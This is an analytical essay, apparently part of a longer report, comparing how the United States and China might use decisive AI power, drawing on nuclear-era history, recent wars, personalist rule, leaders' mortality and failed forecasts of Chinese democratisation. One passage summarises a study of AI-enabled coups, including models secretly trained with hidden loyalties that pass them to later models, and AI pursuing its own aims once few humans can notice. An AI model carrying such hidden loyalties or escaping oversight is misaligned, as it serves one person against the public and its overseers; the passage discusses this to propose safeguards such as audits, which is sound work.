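China's long record of not attacking faraway countries is only weak evidence that its aims are limited. Suppose that, while weak, a country with limited aims would stay out of distant wars 95% of the time, and an ambitious but patient one would do so 90% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that the country's aims were limited should then move to only about 51%, and China's record justifies a shift of roughly that size. Even friendly experts mix up will and ability. The Sinica Podcast quoted Da Wei of Tsinghua University as saying that China had neither a strong appetite for filling the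 gap in world leadership left by Trump nor the capability to do so.

A country's aims may change, but the argument for suspicion assumes they are fixed and merely hidden. Legro (2007) argued in *What China Will Want* that a rising power's intentions depend on whether its current ideas about foreign policy keep producing the results its leaders promised. On that view, even Xi may not know what China would want as a hegemon.

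China is no longer weak compared with most of its neighbours. How it treats them is better evidence of its intentions, because it has less reason to pretend with countries that cannot retaliate. The record is mixed. In 2011 China settled a border dispute with Tajikistan by accepting less than 4% of the land it had claimed. But since 2016 it has built about 20 villages on land that Bhutan, a country of under a million people, regards as its own. In 2020 it claimed a nature reserve in eastern Bhutan that had not come up in decades of border talks. The reserve is small, but the new claim is evidence against the view that China's claims never grow.

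According to one of the letters replying to Kang and colleagues, China's tolerance of risk has risen with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same. China's conduct in the South China Sea supports this. The line on the map that marks its claim there dates from the 1940s, but China could not enforce it until recently. So far, its growing power has mostly meant tougher enforcement of old claims rather than new ones. This is reassuring for countries that have no territorial dispute with China, such as Brazil, but not for the Philippines, which does.

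The best evidence on whether China would spread its system is how Beijing responds when foreign voters remove governments friendly to it. In 2018 Malaysians unexpectedly voted out a government that had signed large contracts with Chinese companies, and the new prime minister suspended a Chinese-built railway. Beijing renegotiated and cut the price by about a third. A government determined to spread autocracy might instead have tried to return the old ruling party to power. Further evidence could come from whether China stays as relaxed when it has more at stake, such as a naval base, and whether it expands into places from which the United States withdraws.

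This record makes a Chinese crusade against democracy look unlikely, and it gives only modest support to fears of distant conquest. It best supports Weiss's view, but a government that mainly wants to be safe may still try to control people far beyond its borders. China's leaders have so far left most foreigners alone partly because controlling them was not worth the effort, and decisive AI power would change that. The bounties on Hong Kong's exiles have mostly failed because the governments sheltering them refuse to hand them over. A Chinese hegemon could punish those governments severely for refusing, even if it did not care how they came to power.

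## How the United States used earlier periods of unmatched power

Modern China has never been strong enough to dictate terms to the world, but the United States has come close twice. From 1945 to 1949 no other country had an atomic bomb, and after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 no other country had comparable armed forces. The United States showed much more restraint in the first period than in the second, and how reassuring that restraint is depends on the reasons for it.

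### The offer to share the bomb

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman at the United Nations, offered to put atomic energy under international control. He drew on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in which American officials and scientists had proposed an international authority to run uranium mines and all dangerous plants. Baruch added punishments for cheating, with no country able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

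The Soviet Union replied that countries should destroy their bombs first and settle inspection later, and the talks produced no agreement. Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) describes how the physicist Richard Tolman considered whether America should stop making bombs as a sign of good faith. He expected Moscow to answer that production was continuing in secret, or that the Americans probably had a big stockpile already.

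Stalin was building his own bomb and would probably have rejected any plan that let inspectors into his country. But Baruch was also asking him to stop while the Americans kept their weapons. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with Beijing over AI has the same weakness, because the country that is behind must give up its chance of catching up and then trust the leading country to keep its word.

### Preventive war

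Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb, or at least before it had many. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) traces the idea through the armed forces. An official report on the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini argued that America had to be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the report to the White House with the paragraphs making this argument bracketed for Truman's attention. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, openly recommended preventive war in 1950, and the air force removed him from his post.

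Truman rejected the idea of preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. He also kept the atomic bombs out of military custody. Wellerstein (2025) describes a White House meeting in July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, at which the defence secretary and the service chiefs asked for custody of the whole stockpile. Truman told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

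That September he tacitly approved a policy that left any decision to use the bomb to the president, so American restraint depended heavily on his conscience.

### How many bombs there were

Truman also had very little to attack with. According to Restricted Data, the air force asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, about a month after Hiroshima, when there was enough material for one or two. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the later totals:

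| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

Even these figures overstate what was ready to use. In early 1947 the country probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The armed forces thought they needed about 400. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes the Los Alamos laboratory that year as "but a shell" of its wartime self. The size of the stockpile was so secret that the government's scientific advisers closed their notebooks before an official told them the number. Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned how few bombs there were, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

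A larger stockpile might not have been enough either. In May 1949 a military study of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities concluded that they would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

*NSC 68*, a US government policy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war for practical and moral reasons. It argued that atomic bombs alone would not make Moscow surrender, and that a long war would ruin the countries America wanted to protect. A surprise attack would also be repugnant to many Americans and make it harder to create a decent international order after the war. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by then, but the United States was still far ahead. The paper says the United States was not prepared to use that superiority to force agreements on Moscow.

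Morality and weakness both favoured restraint during the years of America's nuclear monopoly, so we cannot tell from that period which mattered more. The Korean War is a better test. By 1953 America had more than a thousand atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many. America lost about 36,000 soldiers in Korea without using one. It no longer had too few bombs, but fear of Soviet retaliation against Europe was still a reason for restraint.

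### What America built instead

The United States shrank its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to roughly 1.5 million two years later. It granted the Philippines independence in 1946. From 1948 it gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, nearly 5% of one year's American national output. It had offered to include the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, but Stalin refused. It also helped create NATO in 1949 and ran a worldwide programme of military aid to friendly countries, as Steven Rearden describes in the Pentagon's official history of the period. By 1952 West Germany and Japan were well on their way to governing themselves as democracies.

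Few victors have treated defeated enemies as well as the United States did after the Second World War. This is probably the best evidence that an American hegemon could be generous. But the generosity was also meant to keep communists out of power in countries that might otherwise have turned to Moscow. A government with decisive AI power would have no such rival, so it would need another reason to be generous.

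### Overthrowing governments in secret

During the Cold War, Washington often tried to replace foreign governments without admitting it. In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert attempts and six overt ones between 1947 and 1989. She found that more than 60% of the covert attempts failed (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2019), and most did not stay secret.

Successful operations could also turn out badly. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister, and the shah then ruled as an autocrat until a revolution in 1979 brought a hostile government to power. In 1954 the CIA helped remove Guatemala's elected president, and a civil war that began six years later killed about 200,000 people. O'Rourke calls some of these operations "hegemonic", meaning they aimed to keep the target government subordinate.

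American incompetence partly protected the governments that Washington tried to overthrow. The CIA backed exiles with little support at home, misread local politics and let its plans leak. Coup attempts might fail much less often with an AI that could read a country's communications and predict which officers would join. Nothing in this record suggests that Washington would have made fewer attempts if more of them had succeeded.

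### Four wars in twenty years

From 1991 the United States could fight almost any country without another great power defending its enemy. In early 1991, with the approval of the UN Security Council, it led a large coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, then stopped without taking Baghdad. The war looked like the beginning of a more lawful world. Estimates of the number of Iraqi soldiers killed range from about 20,000 to 100,000. President George H. W. Bush had urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein, but when many of them tried, American forces stood by while his regime killed tens of thousands.

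In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its persecution of Albanians in Kosovo. NATO acted without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia and China would have vetoed the bombing. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from the bombing, and NATO lost no soldiers in combat. More than 800,000 refugees had fled or been driven out of Kosovo, and most soon returned.

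The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, and Iraq in 2003. The Security Council did not authorise the Iraq invasion, and the weapons of mass destruction that President George W. Bush gave as the main reason did not exist. Three estimates of violent deaths in Iraq over the same period, from March 2003 to June 2006, differ enormously:

| Estimate | Method | Violent deaths |
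|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Civilian deaths in press and official reports | About 48,000 |
| Iraqi government and World Health Organization | Survey of 9,345 households | 151,000 |
| Johns Hopkins researchers, in *The Lancet* | Survey of 1,849 households | 601,000 |

Iraq Body Count's figure is too low because it misses deaths that nobody reported. The Lancet figure is probably much too high. The larger survey contradicts it, and an American association of polling researchers censured its lead author for refusing to disclose parts of his method. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates about 300,000 direct deaths from 2003 to 2023. Insurgents, militias and Iraqi forces killed most of these people, but the invasion had destroyed the state that might have restrained them.

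### Ikenberry's rules and Monteiro's wars

John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a country that has just won a great war can make its position last by limiting its own power. It joins institutions that give weaker states a say and make its conduct predictable, so those states have less reason to resist it. He thought the United States did this more thoroughly after 1945 than any earlier victor had. A democracy can also make its promises of restraint more believable, because foreigners can follow its debates and lobby its politicians. According to Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, Ikenberry's later work allows for weaknesses inside this order.

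Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), reached a gloomier conclusion about unipolarity, a world with only one great power. A small country threatened by one of two great powers can turn to the other, and both have reason to stop the quarrel before it becomes a war between them. In a unipolar world, the small country has no protector. Unsure what the great power intends, it may try to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The great power may then attack to prevent this, even if it only wanted to keep things as they were.

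Monteiro found that great powers spent 18% of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, 16% during the Cold War, and 59% between 1990 and 2011. The last figure covers only the United States, which was at war for 13 of those 22 years. The Cold War average also includes the Soviet Union, but omits its decade of fighting in Afghanistan. The United States alone fought in Korea and Vietnam for about 13 of the Cold War's 44 years, or 30%, so its share of years at war roughly doubled after the Soviet Union collapsed. That is still a large increase, but much smaller than the fourfold one Monteiro's averages suggest. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, objects that Monteiro overlooks domestic politics. The September 11 attacks are another reason not to attribute the whole increase to the distribution of power, since the United States would probably not have invaded Afghanistan without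 them.

Ikenberry and Monteiro largely describe how the United States treated two different groups of countries. The rules benefited its allies most, while it fought its wars against weak adversaries. It also did not always follow the rules. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken the law by arming rebels and mining harbours in Nicaragua. The United States ignored the ruling, much as China ignored the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea.

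### American conduct in 2025 and 2026

Under Trump, even America's allies have had less protection from these rules. He has repeatedly said that Canada should become an American state, and he has demanded Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with tariffs until they let him buy Greenland. Within days, after the Europeans had refused to give in and financial markets had fallen, he dropped the threat and ruled out using force. A country that depended on American AI for its economy and defence would find it harder to refuse such demands.

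He has also used force often:

- In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.
- From September 2025 American forces destroyed boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year without putting any of them on trial.
- In January 2026 they raided Caracas and took Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to New York to face charges.
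- At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran, which killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Removing a leader did not remove the regime in either country. Maduro's vice-president took over in Venezuela, and Khamenei's son succeeded him in Iran.

In 2025 the administration sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in response to the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and an investigation that had covered American forces in Afghanistan. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon and Airbnb had closed his accounts. If people everywhere relied on American AI systems to work, bank and see a doctor, the same sanctions could make ordinary life nearly impossible for the people they target.

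American hostility to the International Criminal Court predates Trump. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use force to free Americans detained by the court. But presidents have treated the court very differently. Trump imposed sanctions on its officials in 2020, Joe Biden lifted them in 2021, and Trump later reimposed them. When the *New York Times* asked Trump in January 2026 what could limit his power abroad, he answered, "My own morality. My own mind. It's the only thing that can stop me."

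### Deaths in American and Chinese wars

People who think China would treat foreigners better often compare how many people have died in each country's wars since 1949. The totals are rough and include deaths that neither country caused directly:

| Wars | Fought by | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | Both | 2.5 to 4 million |
| Vietnam | United States | 1.5 to 3 million |
| Wars after September 11, 2001 | United States | About 900,000 from violence |
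| China's later wars with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam | China | Tens of thousands |

Outside the Korean War, where both countries fought, American wars have killed more than twenty times as many people as Chinese wars. This is a serious mark against the United States. However, the comparison excludes the tens of millions of people who starved in China because of Mao's policies. It also cannot include any wars that American protection of Europe, Japan and South Korea may have prevented.

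The usual objection is that China could fight only its neighbours. Lack of reach explains why it did not invade Iraq, but not why it has avoided a full-scale war with its much weaker neighbours since 1979, while its armed forces have grown enormously. China looks worse than the United States if we compare only what each country did near its own borders, because American invasions in the Americas since 1949 have killed only a few thousand people. But this comparison is too favourable to the United States, which has had weak neighbours and could often use a coup instead of an army.

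The death tolls therefore give good reason to expect an American hegemon to attack some weak countries, since the United States has done so with far less power. They are much weaker evidence that a Chinese hegemon would be gentler.

### How far the precedent goes

Neither 1945 to 1949 nor the period after 1991 gave the United States anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. Monteiro does not count the first period as unipolar, because the Soviet army offset the American atomic bomb. After 1991, Russia, China and even North Korea could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and the United States fought countries that could not. If AI let the United States disable those weapons, China and Russia could become as exposed to American attack as Iraq was in 2003.

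In both periods, other countries were catching up or might do so. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains that American decisions after 1945 depended on how long the nuclear monopoly would last. People who expected it to end soon could use that as an argument for either a treaty or an attack. The monopoly lasted four years, and only a small minority wanted to attack. A government that expected to lose a decisive AI lead within seven months would have much less time to consider alternatives to attacking. A government with a secure lead would not have this reason to attack first, but it would also need allies less.

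American voters have limited past wars mainly because Americans died in them. About 4,500 American soldiers died in Iraq, and the public turned against the war. Kosovo cost no American lives in combat and provoked much less opposition, and the attacks on boats have provoked less still. An army of machines would let a country fight many more wars with few or no deaths on its own side.

How the United States uses unmatched power also depends on who is president. Truman and Trump both had sole authority over nuclear weapons under the same constitution, but Truman hated the bomb, while Trump says that only his own mind can stop him. Two periods are too few to show which kind of president is more typical. The average might not matter anyway, because whoever first held decisive AI power might not leave office in time for a successor to act differently.

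## Rule by one leader and the problem of succession

Truman controlled the first atomic bombs because of a choice his party made in July 1944. Democrats chose him to replace Vice-President Henry Wallace on the ticket. Wallace later lost a cabinet job for urging a softer policy towards Moscow. Truman became president when Franklin Roosevelt died nine months later, and learned the details of the bomb only then. A government that gains decisive AI power might also have a leader whom hardly anyone expected. How much this would matter depends on how far the leader can act alone.

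### Eight questions about a dictator

The political scientist Barbara Geddes at first sorted dictatorships into military, single-party and personalist ones. But a regime can change without falling. Mao could destroy almost any colleague, while Hu Jintao, who led the same party from 2002 to 2012, had to bargain with his. So in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz scored each dictatorship every year, using eight yes-or-no questions:

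- Does high office depend on loyalty to the leader?
- Did the leader create a new ruling party?
- Does the leader choose the party's top committee?
- Does that committee simply approve what the leader decides?
- Does the leader personally control the security services?
- Does the leader promote officers for loyalty?
- Does the leader purge officers without a fair trial?
- Has the leader set up a personal armed force?

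The answers do not count equally. A statistical model estimates how personalist a regime is, θ, by assuming that for each question:

*chance of a yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

*b* is the level of personalism at which a yes answer is as likely as a no, and *a* is how sharply the question separates more personalist regimes from less personalist ones. The final score runs from 0 to 1.

The original scores stop in 2010, before Xi took over. He would now probably get a yes on six of the eight questions and a no on the other two, because he inherited his party and has no separate army of his own, although since 2018 the paramilitary police have answered only to the military commission he chairs. The question about purges is harder to interpret than the others, because a leader who purges officers may be strong or may be afraid of them.

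### Wars and deaths in office

Jessica Weeks finds that party-run dictatorships start no more conflicts than democracies, but this depends on insiders who can punish the leader. Her *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) argues that civilian officials can hold a leader to account for a foolish war, and that they are more sceptical of force than the officers who run a junta. Under personalist rule, nobody can effectively hold the leader to account. The same party can check its leader in one decade and not in another. UW–Madison's profile of her, *Jessica Weeks*, describes Mao and Saddam Hussein as leaders whom nobody checked. The Chinese Communist Party fought most of its wars under Mao, which fits her theory, but there were too few wars to prove much.

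*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) covers 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in about nine out of ten cases. Insiders usually have good reason to agree on a replacement quickly, since they could all lose their positions in a fight over the succession. Xi's death in office would therefore probably not end Communist Party rule.

A leader's death could still change a great deal. Within a month of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty for about a million prisoners, and within five months the fighting in Korea had ended. Mao's successors arrested his widow and her closest allies less than a month after he died.

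### Xi's purges and his missing heir

In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi's more powerful posts, as head of the party and of its military commission, had no legal term limit, only a recent custom of stepping down after about ten years. HeadTopics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화* reports that the next party congress, in the second half of 2027, will probably give him another five years as party leader. The legislature decides separately on the presidency in 2028 and could keep him in that post until 2033.

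Xi has removed most of the generals he promoted. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who used to run its discipline body. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) cites a count of more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026. In October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 members, 16 of them from the armed forces. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri* puts the number of members expelled in Xi's third term at 51, compared with 35 in his first and five in his second.

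Corruption may explain some of this. Victor Shih, a San Diego scholar of Chinese politics, notes in Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026) that hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases pass through the commission every year. But the fall of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior general and an old associate of Xi's, looks more like the result of a dispute over power. According to Deccan Herald's *China Military Crisis*, Zhang by some accounts objected when Xi wanted to promote the general leading the purge to a rank rivalling Zhang's, and he was removed within months.

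The purges probably make a big war less likely in the short run, since an army that has lost its commanders is less ready to fight. But they also removed Zhang Youxia, who had fought in Vietnam in 1979 and would have been one of the chief decision-makers on Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese President Xi Jinping makes rare public reference to recent military purges*. Zhang had the standing to tell Xi if he thought an invasion would fail, and it is harder to see who would do that now.

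Xi will be 74 at the congress and has named no successor. Analysts quoted in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) say choosing one would be risky for him, because an heir gives ambitious officials someone else to please and may get tired of waiting. Mao fell out with two chosen heirs, and the second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* relays the writer Deng Yuwen's view that a pool of candidates is forming among officials born in the 1970s. One is Zhu Junmin, who became acting mayor of Shanghai in September. Deng doubts that a recognised heir will emerge before the congress.

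If Xi died tomorrow, the Central Committee would have to choose a new party leader without an obvious candidate, and Zhang Shengmin would be the only remaining member of the military commission. In the United States, the vice-president would take over the same day, as happened all eight times a sitting president died.

### Trump's party and the third term

Leaders can also dominate a democracy. In *Personalism in Democracies* (2021), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright built an index of personalism in democracies from 1991 to 2020 and found that it had risen. Their article *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* links personalism to a higher probability of democratic erosion. The link does not by itself show that personalism causes erosion, since voters who have lost faith in institutions may choose personalist leaders. *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (2021), by Frantz,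 Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, calls a party personalist to the extent that it exists to advance its leader's career and the leader controls it more than other senior figures do.

The Republican Party now fits this description fairly well, though not completely. In December 2025, 21 Republican state senators in Indiana helped defeat a new congressional map that Trump had demanded.

Trump has more control over the executive branch. In February 2025 he ordered its employees to accept his and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. The same month he dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his defence secretary removed senior military lawyers, whose job includes telling commands when an order is illegal. His administration also planned to make about 50,000 civil servants easier to fire. Xi has a similar aim, but the officers Trump's administration removed lost their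 jobs, whereas two of Xi's former defence ministers received suspended death sentences.

The clearest difference is that Trump must leave office on a set date. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being "elected to the office of the President more than twice". Trump said in March 2025 that he was "not joking" about another term. The Daily Beast's *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power* reports that at a rally in Iowa in October 2026 he claimed "the right to run again" because he falsely believes he won in 2020. It also reports that he then admitted the amendment left little "wiggle room". By November he said only that he would love to run but that the language was "very exacting".

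IBTimes UK's *Trump Admits He Would 'Love' to Run Again in 2028* explains that experts consider it implausible for Trump to gain a third term by running with Vice-President JD Vance in 2028 and having Vance resign after winning. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible for the presidency from the vice-presidency. Changing the term limit would need approval from 38 states, so 13 could block it. Talking about a third term may still help Trump keep control of his party, because rivals cannot yet ignore him. A professor quoted in Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) says that Roosevelt's hedging before the 1940 election held other Democrats back.

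### When nobody has to say yes

However many disloyal officers a leader dismisses, the replacements can disobey too. Xi said this year that the military "must never have anyone who harbors a divided heart toward the party". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, that AI could supply this kind of loyalty and free a leader from needing anyone's cooperation. They describe three routes:

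1. A leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey that leader alone.
2. Somebody secretly trains a model to serve one person. If the model then helps train later models, it could pass the hidden loyalty on.
3. A small group keeps the best AI to itself and uses it for strategy, hacking and persuasion that nobody else can match.

The first route might not look like a coup while it is happening. A president could replace clerks with AI to save money, and do the same with pilots to keep them out of danger, and each replacement would leave slightly fewer people who could refuse an illegal order. The third route could work for the head of a company as well as for a president.

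All three routes also risk loss of control, because a ruler who had dismissed most of the people would have few left to notice if the AI began to pursue its own aims.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to follow the law rather than one person, and to refuse to help with coups. They also propose audits for hidden loyalties, strong security around the models, and several suppliers for the armed forces, so that no single system runs most of the military. They would give more people access to the best models and information about what those models can do.

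The United States has weak versions of some of these safeguards. Anthropic tells Claude not to help with illegitimate seizures of power, the White House Accord provides for outside auditors, and the Pentagon buys from more than one company. But no law requires a government model to refuse to help a president carry out a coup, and the Accord does not direct auditors to look for hidden loyalties. Requiring a model to obey the law would also be a poor safeguard if the model accepted the president's interpretation of the law, as Trump has ordered human employees to do.

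China's published rules would make a chatbot refuse to help people overthrow the party, but none of them requires a model to refuse orders from the party's leader. China also has several good AI developers, but the party can give orders to all of them. A strong Politburo and military commission would have been China's best protection against a leader with a loyal AI army, but Xi has weakened both.

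### What the life tables say

Some simple arithmetic shows who might actually hold this power. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the chance that a person of each age will die within a year. For American men it is roughly 3% at 73, Xi's age, and 6% at 80, Trump's age. To find the chance of dying within five years, multiply the chances of surviving each year and subtract the result from 1. For Xi this gives:

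*1 − (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96) = 0.17*

The table below applies the same method to both men. Its last two columns assume that good medical care halves each man's risk at every age.

| | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | 5 years, half the risk | 10 years, half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi dies | 17% | 40% | 9% | 22% |
| Trump dies | 32% | 66% | 18% | 42% |

The figures are rounded. Chinese men in their seventies probably die at somewhat higher rates than American men, so a Chinese table would raise Xi's figures a little. But neither man is typical, because both have excellent doctors, and most American presidents who died naturally had outlived the average man of their age. Better medicine could also make today's tables obsolete. In September 2025 Xi was heard on an open microphone telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century.

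Trump is the likelier of the two to die within five years, but the Constitution removes him from office long before that. Adding the scheduled changes of office gives a different picture:

| If AI becomes decisive in | Likely American leader | Likely Chinese leader |
|---|---|---|
| November 2028 | Trump (88%), otherwise Vance | Xi (94%) |
| November 2031 | The winner of the 2028 election | Xi (83%) |
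| November 2036 | The winner of the 2032 election | Xi (60%) |

The percentages are based only on the ordinary death rates, but Xi could also retire, become too ill to rule or lose a struggle inside the party. If he had a 1% chance each year of losing power in such a struggle and a 30% chance of retiring at the 2032 congress, his chance of still leading China in November 2036 would fall from 60% to about 38%.

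### Comparing successors

The value of either country's lead is an average over its possible leaders, weighted by how likely each is to hold office when the power arrives. Suppose that AI becomes decisive in November 2031, and that the next American president is equally likely to be someone whose rule would be worth 80 out of 100 or someone whose rule would be worth 30. The American average is then 55. Suppose also that Xi's rule would be worth 35 and a successor's 50. If there is an 83% chance that Xi is still in power, China's average is about 38.

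Someone who believed these invented numbers should prefer an American lead by 17 points. But the two possible American presidents differ by 50 points, and this person should prefer a Chinese lead if the worse one won in 2028. A campaigner with these views might do more good by working on the 2028 election than on export controls.

The choice of successor matters more when the successor inherits more power. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. Economic growth changed noticeably after these deaths in autocracies but not in democracies, probably because other institutions limited what a new democratic leader could do. So today the choice of successor should matter more in China than in the United States. If AI let a president act without officials, judges or soldiers, the United States would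 lose much of this protection, and its next president's character would matter about as much as that of China's next leader.

Ambitious Chinese officials all praise Xi, so nobody can reliably judge in advance what a successor would do. Nikita Khrushchev praised Stalin for decades before denouncing him in 1956. But Khrushchev could change course because Stalin's police and ministries obeyed the new leaders after Stalin died. If a leader trained AI to keep enforcing the same policies after the leader's death, a successor might be unable to change them.

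## Failed predictions of Chinese liberalisation and the chance of change under AI

In the 1990s, many Americans expected China to become freer, whoever led it, because its people were getting richer. China has since become richer than they forecast, but its government is no more democratic. People who hope that a party-state with decisive AI power would soften over time rely on some of the same reasoning.

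### Rowen's forecast

The forecasters drew on modernisation theory, the idea that economic development leads to democracy. In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset showed that richer countries were more often democracies. He thought wealth helped democracy by bringing education, a larger middle class and less desperate politics.

Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford, used this pattern to predict in his 1996 article *The Short March* that China would become a democracy "around the year 2015". More exactly, he expected Freedom House to rate China at least Partly Free, the middle of its three categories, by then. *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (Rowen 2001) corrected his income projection and moved the date to 2020. His main evidence was that in 1998 Freedom House rated all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 a person, excluding oil exporters, at least Partly Free, and 28 of them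 Free. China would reach that income by 2020 if its income per person grew by 4.5% a year. A Hoover Institution article making the same case added that South Korea's freedom score had risen from 33 in 1974 to 84 in 1995.

Rowen also saw promising changes inside China. The country had about 3,000 lawyers when its economic reforms began and 110,000 by 1997, and a 1989 law let citizens challenge officials in court. But in July of 2015, the year he had first named, police detained or questioned about 300 human-rights lawyers and activists.

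| China | 1998 | 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, in 1998 dollars | about $2,800 | about $9,000 | about $14,000 |
| Freedom House score, out of 100 | 7 | 16 | 9 |

The income figures are approximate and adjusted for China's lower prices. The 1998 score used a different method and is not comparable with the later ones, but Freedom House has put China in its lowest category throughout. China passed Rowen's income threshold a few years before 2015. Hot Air's *Five ways China could become a democracy* (2013) placed China well inside a "zone of democratic transition" because few dictatorships without oil had survived at such incomes.

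### Clinton's case for trade

In 2000 President Clinton asked Congress to give China permanent normal trading status as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) argued that this would weaken the Communist Party's control. The Chinese state had been most people's employer, landlord and shopkeeper. As state firms shrank, it would have fewer ways to control people, who would "demand a greater say". He also expected the internet to weaken the party's control, and joked that Beijing's attempt to restrict it was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

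China now has more than a billion internet users, and the party is fairly effective at censoring what they read. Clinton was closer to right about state employment, which fell sharply in the cities. Advanced AI might undo that change. If machines did most of the work and people lived on government payments, the party would again control nearly everyone's income.

### Whether wealth creates democracies or preserves them

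Rich countries could be mostly democratic even if wealth did not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies. Suppose every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year. Poor democracies have a 6% chance of collapsing each year, while rich ones never collapse. In the long run, about a quarter of poor countries and nearly all rich countries would be democracies.

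Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that democracies were not much likelier to emerge in richer countries but lasted far longer there. A democracy with an income below $1,000 a person, in 1985 dollars, could expect to last about eight years. No democracy with an income above $6,055 a person had collapsed. Rowen cited Przeworski's work, including the claim that rich democracies were "impregnable", but that claim concerned existing democracies and gave no reason to expect China to become one.

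Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, questioned whether wealth caused either pattern. Democracy might make countries richer, or some older difference between countries might explain both their wealth and their politics. The economists estimated an equation of this form:

*democracy now = a × democracy five years ago + b × income five years ago + country effect + period effect*

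The country effect accounts for everything about a country that does not change, such as its colonial history, so *b* measures whether a country becomes more democratic after its own income rises. Adding country effects reduced *b* from clearly positive to about zero for 1960 to 2000. A later paper from the same research, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, found that high income did not prevent democracies from collapsing either.

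A few decades of data may be too short to detect a slow effect of income on democracy. Carles Boix's *Democracy, Development and the International System* uses data going back to the nineteenth century and does find an effect. Income alone also correctly predicts whether a country is a democracy in 76% of yearly observations since the Second World War, though it now wrongly predicts that China is one.

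Rowen may have predicted democracy too early. *The Longest March* (2018) reran his model and found that it did not predict democracy in China before 2030 to 2035. So China has not refuted every version of modernisation theory. But if decisive AI arrives around 2028, as Anthropic's forecast allows, the party could have it before the earliest date the theory gives for change in China.

### What engagement was supposed to achieve

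In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had worked on foreign policy in the Obama administration, wrote in *The China Reckoning* that American trade and diplomacy "have not brought political and economic openness" to China. They thought Washington had badly overestimated its power to shape China.

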